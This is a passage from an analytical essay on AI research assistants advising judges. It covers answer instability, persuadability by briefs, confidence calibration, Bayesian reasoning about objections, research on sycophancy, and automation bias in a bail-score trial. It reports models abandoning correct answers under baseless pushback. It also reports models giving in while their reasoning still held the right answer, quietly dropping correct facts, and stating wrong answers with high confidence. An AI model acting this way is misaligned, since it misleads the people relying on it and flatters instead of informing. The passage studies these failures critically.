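The judges also applied the cap in only 31% of cases, while the experimenters' reading of the law required it in 46%. They may have been reluctant to compensate a badly injured woman for only a third of her loss. Legal realists, who hold that judges do and sometimes should look beyond the formal rule, would see this as a virtue, because softening rules prevents unjust results and is part of how the law develops. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment. A model that always applies the rule as written would have been "correct" in every case without ever raising an objection to the rule.

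Posner and Saran add that if following precedent were the measure of good judging, law students would be better judges than judges are, which hardly anyone believes. This argument is weaker than it looks, because students may apply a written precedent more faithfully in a short exercise and still be worse at the rest of the job. Also, no judge in the war crimes experiment gave the defendant's character as a reason, so it is hard to defend the influence of character as a considered departure from the rule.

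This dispute matters less for a research assistant than for a machine that decides cases, because the judge can still depart from the rule. An objection from a strong recent model is good evidence that the rule as written supports a different result from the judge's. If the law is a fixed rule, the judge has probably made a mistake, but if it is a standard, the judge may have weighed the factors differently, and the objection mainly shows what the opinion needs to explain.

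### The same hard question asked twenty times

The experimenters in those studies thought the law had an answer, but many disputes that reach an appeals court have no obvious one. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) built 500 questions from federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. Each question set out the facts and the best arguments for both sides, then asked which party should win. The researchers asked each model every question 20 times in identical words, with the models set to be as consistent as possible.

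A model counted as unstable on a question if its 20 answers were not all the same. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The models were mostly unstable on different questions, and all three were unstable on only 24 of the 500. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The answers in each pair weighed the same arguments differently.

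These models date from 2024, and newer ones answer more consistently. In a 2026 experiment on similar questions, described below, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer in at least 95% of runs when it saw no arguments from either side, and GPT-5.1 did so in about 90%. A judge who asks only once could still get one of the model's less common answers, stated as confidently as its usual one.

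Chambers can detect unstable answers by asking the same question several times in separate sessions. If the answers differ, the assistant has no settled view to weigh against the judge's. Consistent answers can still be wrong. Claude 3.5 answered nearly nine questions in ten consistently, yet its answers matched the court's actual result only 53% of the time. A low match rate is expected on questions that divided the judges, but it shows that consistency does not prove an answer right. Agreement from a second model does not prove it either. The three models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of answers, well above their agreement with the courts. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that similar training may be one reason, and two models that share a source of error cannot confirm each other's answers.

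### The pull of the better brief

An assistant usually forms its view after reading the parties' briefs, and one brief may be much better than the other. Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much this matters in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 cases that had divided appeal judges in the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. Four models of differing ability wrote arguments for each side. Twenty model set-ups, some of them the same model with more or less reasoning, then decided the cases in about 24,000 trials. Three of the four advocate models were also among the judges. Each advocate model was assigned to a side at random, so its success could not come from having the better cases.

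If one advocate wins *m*₁ of *n* trials against another and the other wins *m*₂, the deciding model's persuadability for that pair is

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*.

The score is 0 when the two advocates win equally often and 0.5 when one always wins. Every model tested scored significantly above zero. Across all pairs, the stronger advocate won an average of 58% to 71% of the time, depending on which model decided. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

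Some of this is desirable, because a judge should respond to good arguments. An advocate model won slightly more often when given a summary of the arguments from the real case, so legal content had some effect. But the deciding models did not seem to value quite what lawyers value. Two law graduates compared the same advocates' work and, like the models, ranked GPT-5.1 first, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, whereas the models consistently did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 comparisons, so their judgments are an uncertain standard. Nobody has run the same test on judges, and *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) acknowledges that its results cannot show whether models are easier to persuade than people.

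A low persuadability score is not always a good sign. GPT-5 nano, a small model, had the lowest average persuadability when set to minimal reasoning, but it also changed its decision in 58% of trials when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides. It seems to have scored low because it could not tell a strong argument from a weak one, not because it resisted persuasion. The larger models were steadier, but swapping the order still changed the result in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 14% to 17% for GPT-5.1. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in simplified criminal cases. The order of the evidence affected the judgments of GPT-4o and, less strongly, GPT-5.2, and careful prompting did not reliably remove the effect.

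In a further test, Suttle and Lillis gave each model only an argument against the conclusion it had reached on its own. With more reasoning allowed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides in 11% of trials, but in 55% when the conversation also included its own first answer and presented the argument as the user's reply. GPT-5.1 showed no such jump. These are not flip rates, which measure how often a model gives way to an objection that gives no supporting argument, because the user's reply contained a real legal argument. But the argument was the same in both settings, which suggests that Claude was yielding partly to the user.

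Suttle told Legal Futures, in *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, that a model doing "research and case analysis" shapes decisions even if it doesn't make them. The judge in the late claim therefore risks counting the same persuasive writing twice. Suppose the defendant's brief is excellent, the claimant's is poor, and the judge leans towards dismissal after reading both. If the assistant reads the same briefs and agrees, its agreement may reflect only the same skilful writing, and adds little to what the judge already knew.

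A better procedure is to ask the assistant the legal question before it sees either brief, then again with the briefs in each order. The assistant should tell the judge whether its answer changed and what changed it. If the answer changed because of a decision that the first search missed, the judge can read that decision. If it changed only because of the order of the briefs, the judge should give the conclusion no weight.

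### Stated confidence and calibration

A judge might ask the assistant how sure it is. The answer is useful only if the assistant is well calibrated, which means its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on several sets of questions, from science trivia to logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long seen in people. On the hardest version of a task about predicting lifespans, they stated 34% confidence on average when their chance of being right was about 10%. Stated confidence is least reliable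 on hard questions, which are the ones where a judge most wants a second opinion.

None of those questions was about the law, but Demir measured confidence on legal material in a pilot for his test of missing legal authority. He asked GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, to identify the holding of a cited case and state its confidence. When none of the listed holdings was correct, it still picked one 60% of the time, and its average confidence in those picks was 91%. Its expected calibration error was 0.29. This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, weighted by group size. Two models that return probabilities instead of text had errors of 0.07 and 0.08 on the same items.

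Confidence may mislead most where the law has recently changed. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer chatbots on 60 problems in Indian contract law. Ten of the problems depended mainly on a 2018 reform that made it easier to have a court enforce a contract as agreed. The chatbots scored between 80% and 100% on basic topics such as offer and acceptance, but on those ten problems GPT-5.2 scored 70%, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. The researchers suspect that decades of older judgments outweighed the newer statute, though their test could not establish the cause. Meta AI gave a wrong answer while rating its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 on 31.7% of all 60 problems, Perplexity on 15.0% and GPT-5.2 on 6.7%. The instructions told each chatbot to rule as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have inflated its confidence.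 A judge with long experience of the old law could also apply it by mistake, and a chatbot's confident agreement would then reinforce the error.

The most accurate model is not always the best calibrated, as *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) found in a test of 15 leading models on general questions. Even good calibration may not help the judge, because a model can be perfectly calibrated by attaching the same number to every answer (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026). An assistant that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% makes no calibration error, but the judge cannot tell from the number which of its objections to take seriously. The number helps with that only if it is higher when the assistant is right than when it is wrong.

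The assistant should state its confidence as a percentage in a memo only if someone has checked its percentages against legal questions with known answers. Demir found that ignoring GPT-6 Luna's answers below 90% confidence removed many of the wrong ones, but he needed questions with known answers to find the right cut-off. Without that check, the assistant should give its sources and reasons, and report whether repeated runs gave the same answer.

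### What an objection is worth, and what silence is worth

How much an objection is worth depends on three rates: how often the judge is wrong, how often the assistant objects when the judge is wrong, and how often it objects when the judge is right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines them. The figures below are invented because nobody has measured these rates for a judge and an assistant at work.

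Suppose that the judge's first view is wrong in 15% of cases, and that the assistant objects to 80% of wrong views and 10% of right ones. The chance that the judge is wrong, given an objection, is

(0.80 × 0.15) / (0.80 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.85) = 0.12 / 0.205 ≈ 59%.

In 1,000 cases, the judge starts out wrong in 150 and right in 850. The table compares this assistant with one that objects to only 20% of the judge's wrong views but raises as many false alarms.

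| | Judge wrong | Judge right | Chance that the judge is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that catches 80% of errors: objects | 120 | 85 | 59% |
| Assistant that catches 80% of errors: silent | 30 | 765 | 4% |
| Assistant that catches 20% of errors: objects | 30 | 85 | 26% |
| Assistant that catches 20% of errors: silent | 120 | 765 | 14% |

When the assistant that catches 80% of errors objects, the chance of error rises from 15% to 59%, which is ample reason for the judge to reopen the question. If it stays silent, the chance falls to 4%, so the judge can proceed with more confidence.

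With the assistant that catches only 20% of errors, silence only lowers the chance of error from 15% to 14%. The judge cannot see this from the conversation, because both assistants are usually silent, the first in 795 cases out of 1,000 and the second in 885. A judge who takes the second assistant's silence as approval will be wrongly reassured in 120 cases. An assistant that tends to agree with its user does harm in this way, because the judge can learn almost nothing from its silence.

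Even with the better assistant, 41% of objections are false alarms, so the judge should treat an objection as a reason to look again, not as a verdict. Suppose each question has only two possible answers and the judge accepts every objection. With the assistant that catches 80% of errors, the judge would correct 120 mistakes and make 85 new ones, ending with 115 wrong decisions instead of 150. With the assistant that catches 20%, the judge would correct 30 and make 85 new ones, ending with 205. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, could therefore leave a judge worse off than having no assistant. A judge who checked each objection and always resolved it correctly would still be left with the errors the assistant missed, which number 30 with the better assistant and 120 with the other.

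The weight of an objection also depends on the first of the three rates, how often the judge starts out wrong. If that rate is only 5%, the judge has a 30% chance of being wrong when the better assistant objects, instead of 59%. An experienced judge on a familiar point of law can therefore reasonably give the same objection less weight than a new judge in an unfamiliar field.

How often the assistant objects to wrong views and to right ones will also depend on the question. On a question governed by a fixed rule, a strong model may object to nearly every wrong view and few right ones. On a question that divides appeal judges, its objections may be close to chance. If it objects to half of the wrong views and half of the right ones, an objection leaves the chance of error unchanged at 15%. A single reliability figure for the assistant would hide this difference.

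The calculation applies only while the judge has no evidence beyond the objection itself. In version A, the assistant supplies the higher court's decision. Once the judge has read it and confirmed that it is binding and still good law, the assistant's track record no longer matters.

### Separating two kinds of doubt in version B

In version B, where the only two decisions on hospital stays conflict, an assistant might write, "I am not sure that this claim is late." That is honest, but the judge can do little with it without knowing what the assistant is unsure about. The doubt could be about what the law is, which the judge can address by doing more research or by choosing between the two decisions. It could also be about how a court would apply the law to this claimant, which may require more evidence.

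Suppose that the court that paused the limit did so because the patient had been too ill to instruct a lawyer, and that the record in this case gives the dates of the hospital stay but says nothing about the claimant's condition. The assistant could then write:

> I searched the statute and this state's published appeal decisions and found no binding decision on whether a hospital stay pauses the one-year limit. Two courts elsewhere have ruled on the point. One paused the limit and the other refused, and this court may follow either. If it follows the decision that paused the limit, this claim, which came two months late, is in time only if at least two of the claimant's three months in hospital don't count. That decision depended on the patient being too ill to instruct a lawyer, and the record does not show whether this claimant was.

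The first paragraph shows the judge that the planned dismissal is lawful but not inevitable. The second identifies a missing fact and explains when it would matter. Neither contains a percentage, and the judge can check every sentence.

If the judge also wants the assistant's opinion, the assistant should give it separately and explain its basis: "The decision that paused the limit seems better reasoned. I favoured it in seven of ten separate runs and the other decision in three." This shows the judge that the preference is weak. The assistant should not present this as a 70% chance of being right, because the runs measure only how consistent its answers are.

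In Version A, however, the higher court has decided the point, so the assistant should state the holding plainly. Wording such as "it could be argued that the limit pauses" would present settled law as an open question.

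## Why models abandon correct answers when the user objects

In version A of the late claim, the assistant opens its answer with the higher court's decision and quotes the holding. Suppose the judge replies, "I don't think that case applies." Many language models would then change their answer, even though the judge gave no reason and cited neither another case nor anything in the record.

Pushback is a user's objection to an answer, and it is baseless if it brings no new fact, argument or authority. A model's flip rate is the share of its initially correct answers that it abandons under baseless pushback. An assistant with a high flip rate can do excellent research and still leave the judge with a wrong view of the law, because it often abandons correct answers when the judge doubts them.

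### How training on approval rewards agreement

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Developers then train it to give answers that people like. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that score well.

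If the people comparing answers lean towards those that agree with the user, the reward model can learn that lean too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the consequences. Take a user who states a mistaken belief, and let *p* be the chance that the model would agree with it before this training. Training multiplies the chance of each answer by a weight that rises with its score. If agreeing answers have an average weight of *m*₁ and correcting answers *m*₀, the chance of agreement after training is

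*p* *m*₁ / (*p* *m*₁ + (1 − *p*) *m*₀).

Agreement becomes more common whenever *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. If agreeing answers carry twice the weight, a model that would have agreed 20% of the time now agrees 33% of the time, while one that would have agreed 1% of the time now agrees only 2% of the time. The training therefore does much more damage when the model was uncertain of the right answer than when it was confident.

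Shapira and colleagues suggest that people may reward agreement because it feels supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief, or because they share the user's mistake and mark down the correction. The second explanation seems especially likely in law, where a rater without legal training may hold the same misconception as the user. Even if the users in the training data hold opposing views, a reward model can learn to favour agreement with each of them.

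Shapira and colleagues gave publicly available reward models factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, the reward models scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest. Across the full set, a model that had been through approval training agreed with users' mistakes more often than its counterpart without that training. The mathematics assumes unlimited ratings and perfect optimisation, and the reward models behind commercial assistants may differ from the public ones. But the problem has reached commercial products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew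 an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

### How a stated opinion displaces a known answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, examined what happens inside a model when it abandons a correct answer to agree with the user. They tested three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on science questions that each model answered correctly until the user said a wrong option was correct.

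These models process text through a stack of layers. The researchers took the model's internal state at one layer from a run without the user's opinion, copied it into a run with the opinion, and checked whether the right answer came back. In Llama, the answer formed from layer 17 onwards, but copying began to restore the right answer at around layer 12. The opinion was therefore already present when the model retrieved its answer, and it steered the retrieval towards the wrong option. A small set of attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another, caused much of this steering. When the researchers switched those heads off, most of the agreement with the user disappeared, and accuracy on the plain questions hardly fell. In the other two models, the opinion was spread across more heads.

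When the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and named no alternative, only four of the ten most influential heads were the same as when the user named one. Several of the others encoded the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. The judge's reply in version A has features of both kinds of pressure, because it names no other answer but the assistant already knows that the judge plans to dismiss. Whether the same mechanisms operate in much larger models is untested.

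Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which usually helps them keep correct answers. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six older models on questions where the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. OpenAI's o3-mini gave up 5.5% of its correct answers when it had to reply at once and 1.3% when it reasoned first. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, reasoning first raised the rate from 8.1% to 17.2%. When a model's reasoning ended in agreement with the user, it often contained invented facts or faulty calculations, or argued only one side of a question with no single right answer. Its length, vocabulary and tone were much the same as when the user had not suggested an answer, so a judge could not detect the problem from the memo's style.

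### Plain disagreement on legal questions

*Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement*, a study at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, is the closest test of the judge's reply. It pressured models on 180 questions, mainly about American law. Some came from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The rest were new questions in the style of the multiple-choice bar exam, along with invented adversarial scenarios and contract clauses. The pressure was sometimes forceful but never had legal support.

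The three-phase protocol produces several measures, including the accuracy of the model's first answer. Another is the Legal Sycophancy Index, a combined score that gives weight to claims of authority; a lower score suggests a safer model. The Sequential Survival Rate measures how often the model keeps a correct answer through a series of challenges.

Models abandoned initially correct answers in 62.1% of the second phase's 6,305 valid interactions. On four-choice questions, 49.6% of the time they adopted the specific wrong answer that the challenger had planted.

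The study's main finding is that a model's resistance to one kind of pressure poorly predicts its resistance to another. The model that best resisted users who claimed to be attorneys changed its answer on 70.7% of items when the user simply disagreed. The model with the second-best Legal Sycophancy Index had the second-worst Sequential Survival Rate, keeping its correct answer through the whole series on fewer than 7% of items.

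One possible explanation is that a claim of credentials is easy to recognise. A developer could train a model to discount phrases like "as an attorney, I can tell you" without making it better at defending a correct answer. The chance of giving in also grows with repeated challenges. If a model kept its correct answer after 60% of challenges, and each challenge were independent, it would keep that answer through five in a row only about 8% of the time.

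The models all got between 60.0% and 68.9% of their first answers right, but their Legal Sycophancy Index ranged from 0.17 to 0.78. Chambers would therefore learn almost nothing from an assistant's legal exam score about whether it keeps its answers. The study's abstract does not name the models, and their first-answer accuracy was modest, so the 62.1% is a poor estimate for the strongest current systems. An assistant that has just quoted a binding holding may also be less likely to abandon its answer than a model that has picked a multiple-choice option.

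### Whether claimed expertise makes models yield more

Judges are experts, so it matters whether models defer more to people who claim expertise. *PARROT* (Çelebi, El Hussieni and Ezerceli, 2025) asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions from 13 fields. Each question was asked once plainly and once with a false claim attached, such as a confident statement by "an experienced physician" that option B was correct. The follow rate is the share of questions on which the model gave the claimed wrong answer after seeing the claim. The last column below, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of initially correct answers that each model abandoned.

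| Model | Follow rate, all fields | Follow rate, professional law | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.3% | 93.0% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 19.0% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.2% | 13.0% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 3.6% | 8.0% | 1% |

GPT-5 does much better than GPT-4. When GPT-4 went wrong, it also became more certain of the false answer, raising its probability by 0.69 on average. Çelebi and colleagues suggest that the higher rates in law reflect a habit of deferring to legal experts. But the follow rate also counts questions on which the model would have chosen the same wrong answer anyway, as in 35 of GPT-5's 47 cases. Harder questions produce more of these coincidences, and the professional law set had only 100 questions.

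*PARROT* cannot show what the credentials contributed, because it has no version in which the user makes the same claim without them. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) included that comparison in *Talked Out of the Truth*. They tested GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Mistral Small 4 and Grok 4.2 on questions about images, including clock faces, pathology slides and mathematical figures. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly, then had the user press for a wrong answer in one of five ways. The table gives the share of answers that changed to the user's wrong one, averaged across the five models.

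| Form of pressure | Sent with the question | Sent after the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement of the wrong answer | 57.9% | 51.7% |
| Claimed authority | 45.1% | 34.8% |
| What other people think | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| The user's stated belief | 30.2% | 32.6% |
| Strong personal conviction | 24.0% | 23.8% |

The bare statement did more harm than the claim of authority for every model in both settings. A model may treat a bare statement as information about the question and a claim of authority as an attempt to persuade it, though the experiment does not establish this.

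Feng and colleagues found that "A Stanford professor suggests" usually moved models more than the user's own "I think the answer might be". With reasoning, o3-mini abandoned 11.6% of its correct answers after the professor's suggestion and 1.3% after the user's. This is consistent with the earlier result because the user's opinion was tentative, and Islam and colleagues also found that claimed authority did more than a stated belief. Together, the results suggest that expertise adds weight to a hesitant suggestion, but that a flat assertion is effective without it. Judges seldom remind their assistants that they are judges, but on this evidence, simply saying that a case does not apply may be enough to make a model abandon a correct answer.

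None of these experiments tested a model that knew it was assisting a judge who would decide the case. Their results also differ on how far newer models have improved. GPT-5 almost never gave up a correct answer in PARROT, but the five later models in the image study gave way on 31% to 79% of questions when a bare statement accompanied the question. Several of those five were smaller, cheaper versions, and reading an image differs from recalling a fact. Still, a good score under one form of pressure does not show that a model will resist the others.

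### Pressure over many turns

A judge who remains unconvinced may object more than once. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how long models withstand repeated objections, using 100 questions that each rest on a false claim. Another AI model played a user who sincerely believed the claim and could not be persuaded, and it had to bring up something new each time. The conversation ended when the model being tested asserted the false claim as its own view, which the researchers call collapse, or after 25 turns.

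| Model | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |

Tang and colleagues ran these tests in July 2026, so the models are recent, though newer ones have since appeared. For each model, the figures include between two and eight questions that it got wrong in its first reply. Claude Sonnet 5 both played the user and scored the replies, and a human checker agreed with 86% of its scores in a sample of these conversations. Few judges would argue a point for 25 turns, so the five-turn results are more realistic, and they are still poor.

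Models often gave in to the user while their written reasoning still contained the right answer. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek explained that the sensors detect metal and kept to this answer for eleven turns, then agreed with the user. In its reasoning for that reply, it described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correction, but the reply didn't include one. The reasoning still contained the correct fact in 83% of the analysed cases where DeepSeek and Gemini gave in on these questions, and in half of Claude's. If a model gave in to a judge in this way, asking it to think harder about the law would not necessarily help, because its reasoning would already have the law right.

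A model can also drop its answer without contradicting it. GPT-5.6 Terra got through all 25 turns without collapse on 35 questions, but in 21 of those conversations at least one reply weakened the model's position and left out the correct fact. A judge's assistant that did this would stop mentioning the higher court's decision without ever stating that the claim was late.

The model's position weakened most often when the user appealed to emotion. On the factual questions, it weakened in 72% of turns when the user expressed anger, compared with 25% when the user simply disagreed and 39% when the user cited a trusted source. The simulated user chose its tactics to suit the conversation, so these figures don't isolate the effect of each tactic. They are still relevant here because a judge could plausibly become irritated with the assistant.

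The same models gave in much less often in a second set of 100 conversations, in which the user pressed a stereotype about a group. GPT-5.6 Terra gave in in 20% of these conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 in 21%. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models to reject stereotypes but have no equivalent training for standing by a correct fact when a user persists.

### When the model adopts the user's framing

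A user can also steer a model before any disagreement arises by how they describe the problem. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* describes how Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability dispute and later wanted to reopen it. Her lawyer refused because she had signed a release. She showed his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. It answered yes, and she fired her lawyers.

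*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied this on a larger scale, with 461 cases built from Chinese and American court opinions. In each case, a model acted as the lawyer, interviewed a simulated client for up to ten turns, and wrote a legal memo. The client described the dispute from one party's point of view, while the scoring relied on the court's findings. One score measured whether the model collected the relevant facts, and another measured whether its memo corrected or qualified the client's account where necessary.

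GPT-5.5, the best of 26 models, scored 0.84 out of 1 for collecting facts and 0.58 for handling them correctly. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.95 for collecting facts and 0.10 for handling them. It asked many relevant questions and invented nothing, but it accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages and never tested whether the client had any right to the bonus.

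Zhang and colleagues treat a wide gap between the two scores as a sign of sycophancy. The gap may also reflect weak legal analysis, which the benchmark cannot rule out because it does not include the same cases told by a neutral narrator. More surprisingly, models did little worse with clients who challenged the lawyer than with cooperative ones, but noticeably worse with clients who relied heavily on the lawyer's guidance or were reluctant to talk. Open argument is therefore not the only thing that can make a model lose its independence.

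In the late claim, the judge first asks for cases that support dismissal. That request already favors dismissal, and an assistant that accepts the framing will give the judge nothing to object to. A test that starts with a correct answer and measures whether the model keeps it would miss this failure.

### Yielding and correcting

In the pushback tests above, the model should never give in to the objection, so a model that never changed an answer would get a perfect score for resistance. That same model would frustrate a judge who had spotted a real error. GPT-5's near-perfect record in PARROT shows that false claims rarely made it abandon a correct answer, but not that it would accept a valid correction.

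*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on their answers to mathematics and medical questions, and counted sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases. The model moved to a right answer in 43.5% of all cases and to a wrong one in about 15%. Even the changes to right answers do not prove good judgment, because a model that switches whenever someone objects will often correct its wrong answers without weighing the objection.

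An assistant corrects itself when it changes its answer because of something another person could check, such as a later statute, a page of the record or a flaw in its own reasoning, and it yields when it changes its answer because the judge wants a different one. To tell the two apart, Stanford Law School describes changing only what the user wants, then changing a fact that ought to matter. In version A, the assistant's account of the holding should be the same whether the judge hopes to grant or deny the motion. Its conclusion that the claim was in time should change if the record turned out to show no hospital stay.

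A judge makes this distinction harder to apply, because a judge's bare objection is itself some evidence. Suppose the assistant is right on 80% of questions of a certain kind, and the judge objects to 90% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. These figures are invented. After an objection, the chance that the assistant was right is

(0.80 × 0.20) / (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.16 / 0.34 ≈ 47%.

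Here the assistant has good reason to doubt itself, although the judge has given no argument. If it has instead read a binding holding and checked that it is still good law, it might start out 98% confident. The same objection lowers its confidence only to about 92%, which justifies rereading the decision but not changing the answer. Repeating the objection should lower it very little further, because the judge's second "I don't think so" adds almost no information. The models in SPINE that gave way after many turns were mostly responding to persistence.

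Even when the assistant has reason to doubt itself, it should not simply adopt the judge's answer. If it changes its conclusion to match and then reports agreement, the judge may mistake their own opinion for independent support. The assistant can say that the judge's doubt has made it less sure, as long as it also says it has found no new authority for the judge's view.

### Why a judge is a hard user

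Unlike most users who argue with a chatbot about traffic lights, a judge usually knows the subject, and may have decided dozens of cases on the same statute. Many of the judge's objections will therefore be right, including some that come without reasons because the judge is busy. An assistant that accepted every objection would often be right, and would please the judge nearly every time. If its developer trained it further on judges' approval, giving way would look like a success, and the cases in which the judge was mistaken would be too few to stand out.

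A judge is also entitled to decide, so on a matter of discretion, or an open question like the one in version B, the assistant is right to accept the judge's choice even if the judge offers no new argument. But the power to decide a case does not include the power to change what an earlier court held. An assistant can draft the dismissal the judge ordered and still describe the higher court's decision accurately. A model may mistake the judge's authority over the outcome for authority over the facts and the law.

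### The judge's reply in version A

A judge who says "I don't think that case applies" may believe that the higher court's remark about hospital stays was dicta, that a later decision narrowed it, or that this claimant's stay is different in some way. The judge may also have skimmed the answer. The assistant can check the first three possibilities by rereading the decision, the citator and the record.

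If nothing new turns up, the assistant should keep its answer and show what it checked:

> I have read the decision again and still think it applies. The court could not rule on the claim without deciding whether a hospital stay pauses the one-year limit, so that point is part of the holding. I found no later decision or amendment that changes it. The record shows an undisputed three months in hospital. Excluding those months, the claim was brought after 11 months. If you have a particular difference in mind, I can check it against the decision.

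This reply doesn't apologise for a mistake the assistant didn't make, and it gives the judge an easy way to supply a reason. A worse reply would begin "You're right, that case is distinguishable" and then invent a distinction. Another bad reply would thank the judge and return to the list of dismissals without mentioning the decision again. That failure is harder to notice because the reply contains no false sentence.

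Suppose the judge answers, "The legislature rewrote that section last year." The assistant may not have known this, and it can look it up. If the new text ends the pause for hospital stays and covers this claim, the higher court's decision no longer controls, and the assistant should change its answer and cite the amendment as the reason. If the new text applies only to injuries after a certain date and this claimant was injured earlier, the decision still controls, and the assistant should quote the provision that sets the date.

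## How judges respond to machine advice

By the end of the exchange in version A, the assistant has kept its answer, quoted the holding and reported what it checked. The judge can still go wrong in two ways. If the assistant is right about the higher court's decision, the judge may reject its answer and dismiss a claim that was in time. If the assistant has misread the decision, the judge may accept its answer and let a late claim go ahead. Anything that makes judges more receptive to the assistant reduces the first risk and increases the second, so it matters which way judges tend to err.

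### Automation bias, anchoring and the discounting of advice

Much of the early research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, concerned aviation. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students performed a simulated flight task, some with instruments alone and some with an additional computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to flag, and many followed its false prompts even though the instruments contradicted them. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' explanation that automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other information or to consider all the information they have.

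Anchoring is the tendency of a person's final judgment to be pulled toward the first answer they see. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 after the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 after it stopped at 65. Anchoring affects judges too. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists several experiments that found it in legal professionals. In one of them, German lawyers threw loaded dice before proposing a sentence for shoplifting, and proposed longer sentences after a high throw.

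Advice discounting is the habit of giving one's own opinion more weight than an adviser's. In 2000 Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger had people estimate the dates of historical events, showed them someone else's estimates and let them revise their answers. People moved towards the advice but stayed closer to their own first answers. Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested that this was because people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's reasons.

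In the case of the late claim, the judge read both briefs and settled on dismissal before consulting the assistant. The judge's own conclusion is then the anchor, and discounting the assistant's advice makes that conclusion harder to change. If the judge had read a memo from the assistant first, the assistant's answer would have been the anchor.

### A risk score at bail hearings

The most rigorous evidence on real judges comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest there, a judicial officer decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return to court (a signature bond) or require a cash deposit first. The Public Safety Assessment is a simple formula that uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

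*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the county tested it. A court employee numbered the cases as they arrived, and the judge received a printout with the scores and the recommendation only when the number was even. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes described the person's job, family and ties to the area. The first year produced 1,891 usable cases.

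The table, from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compares the judge's decisions with the recommendations.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Score: cash bail; judge: signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Score: signature bond; judge: cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
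| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

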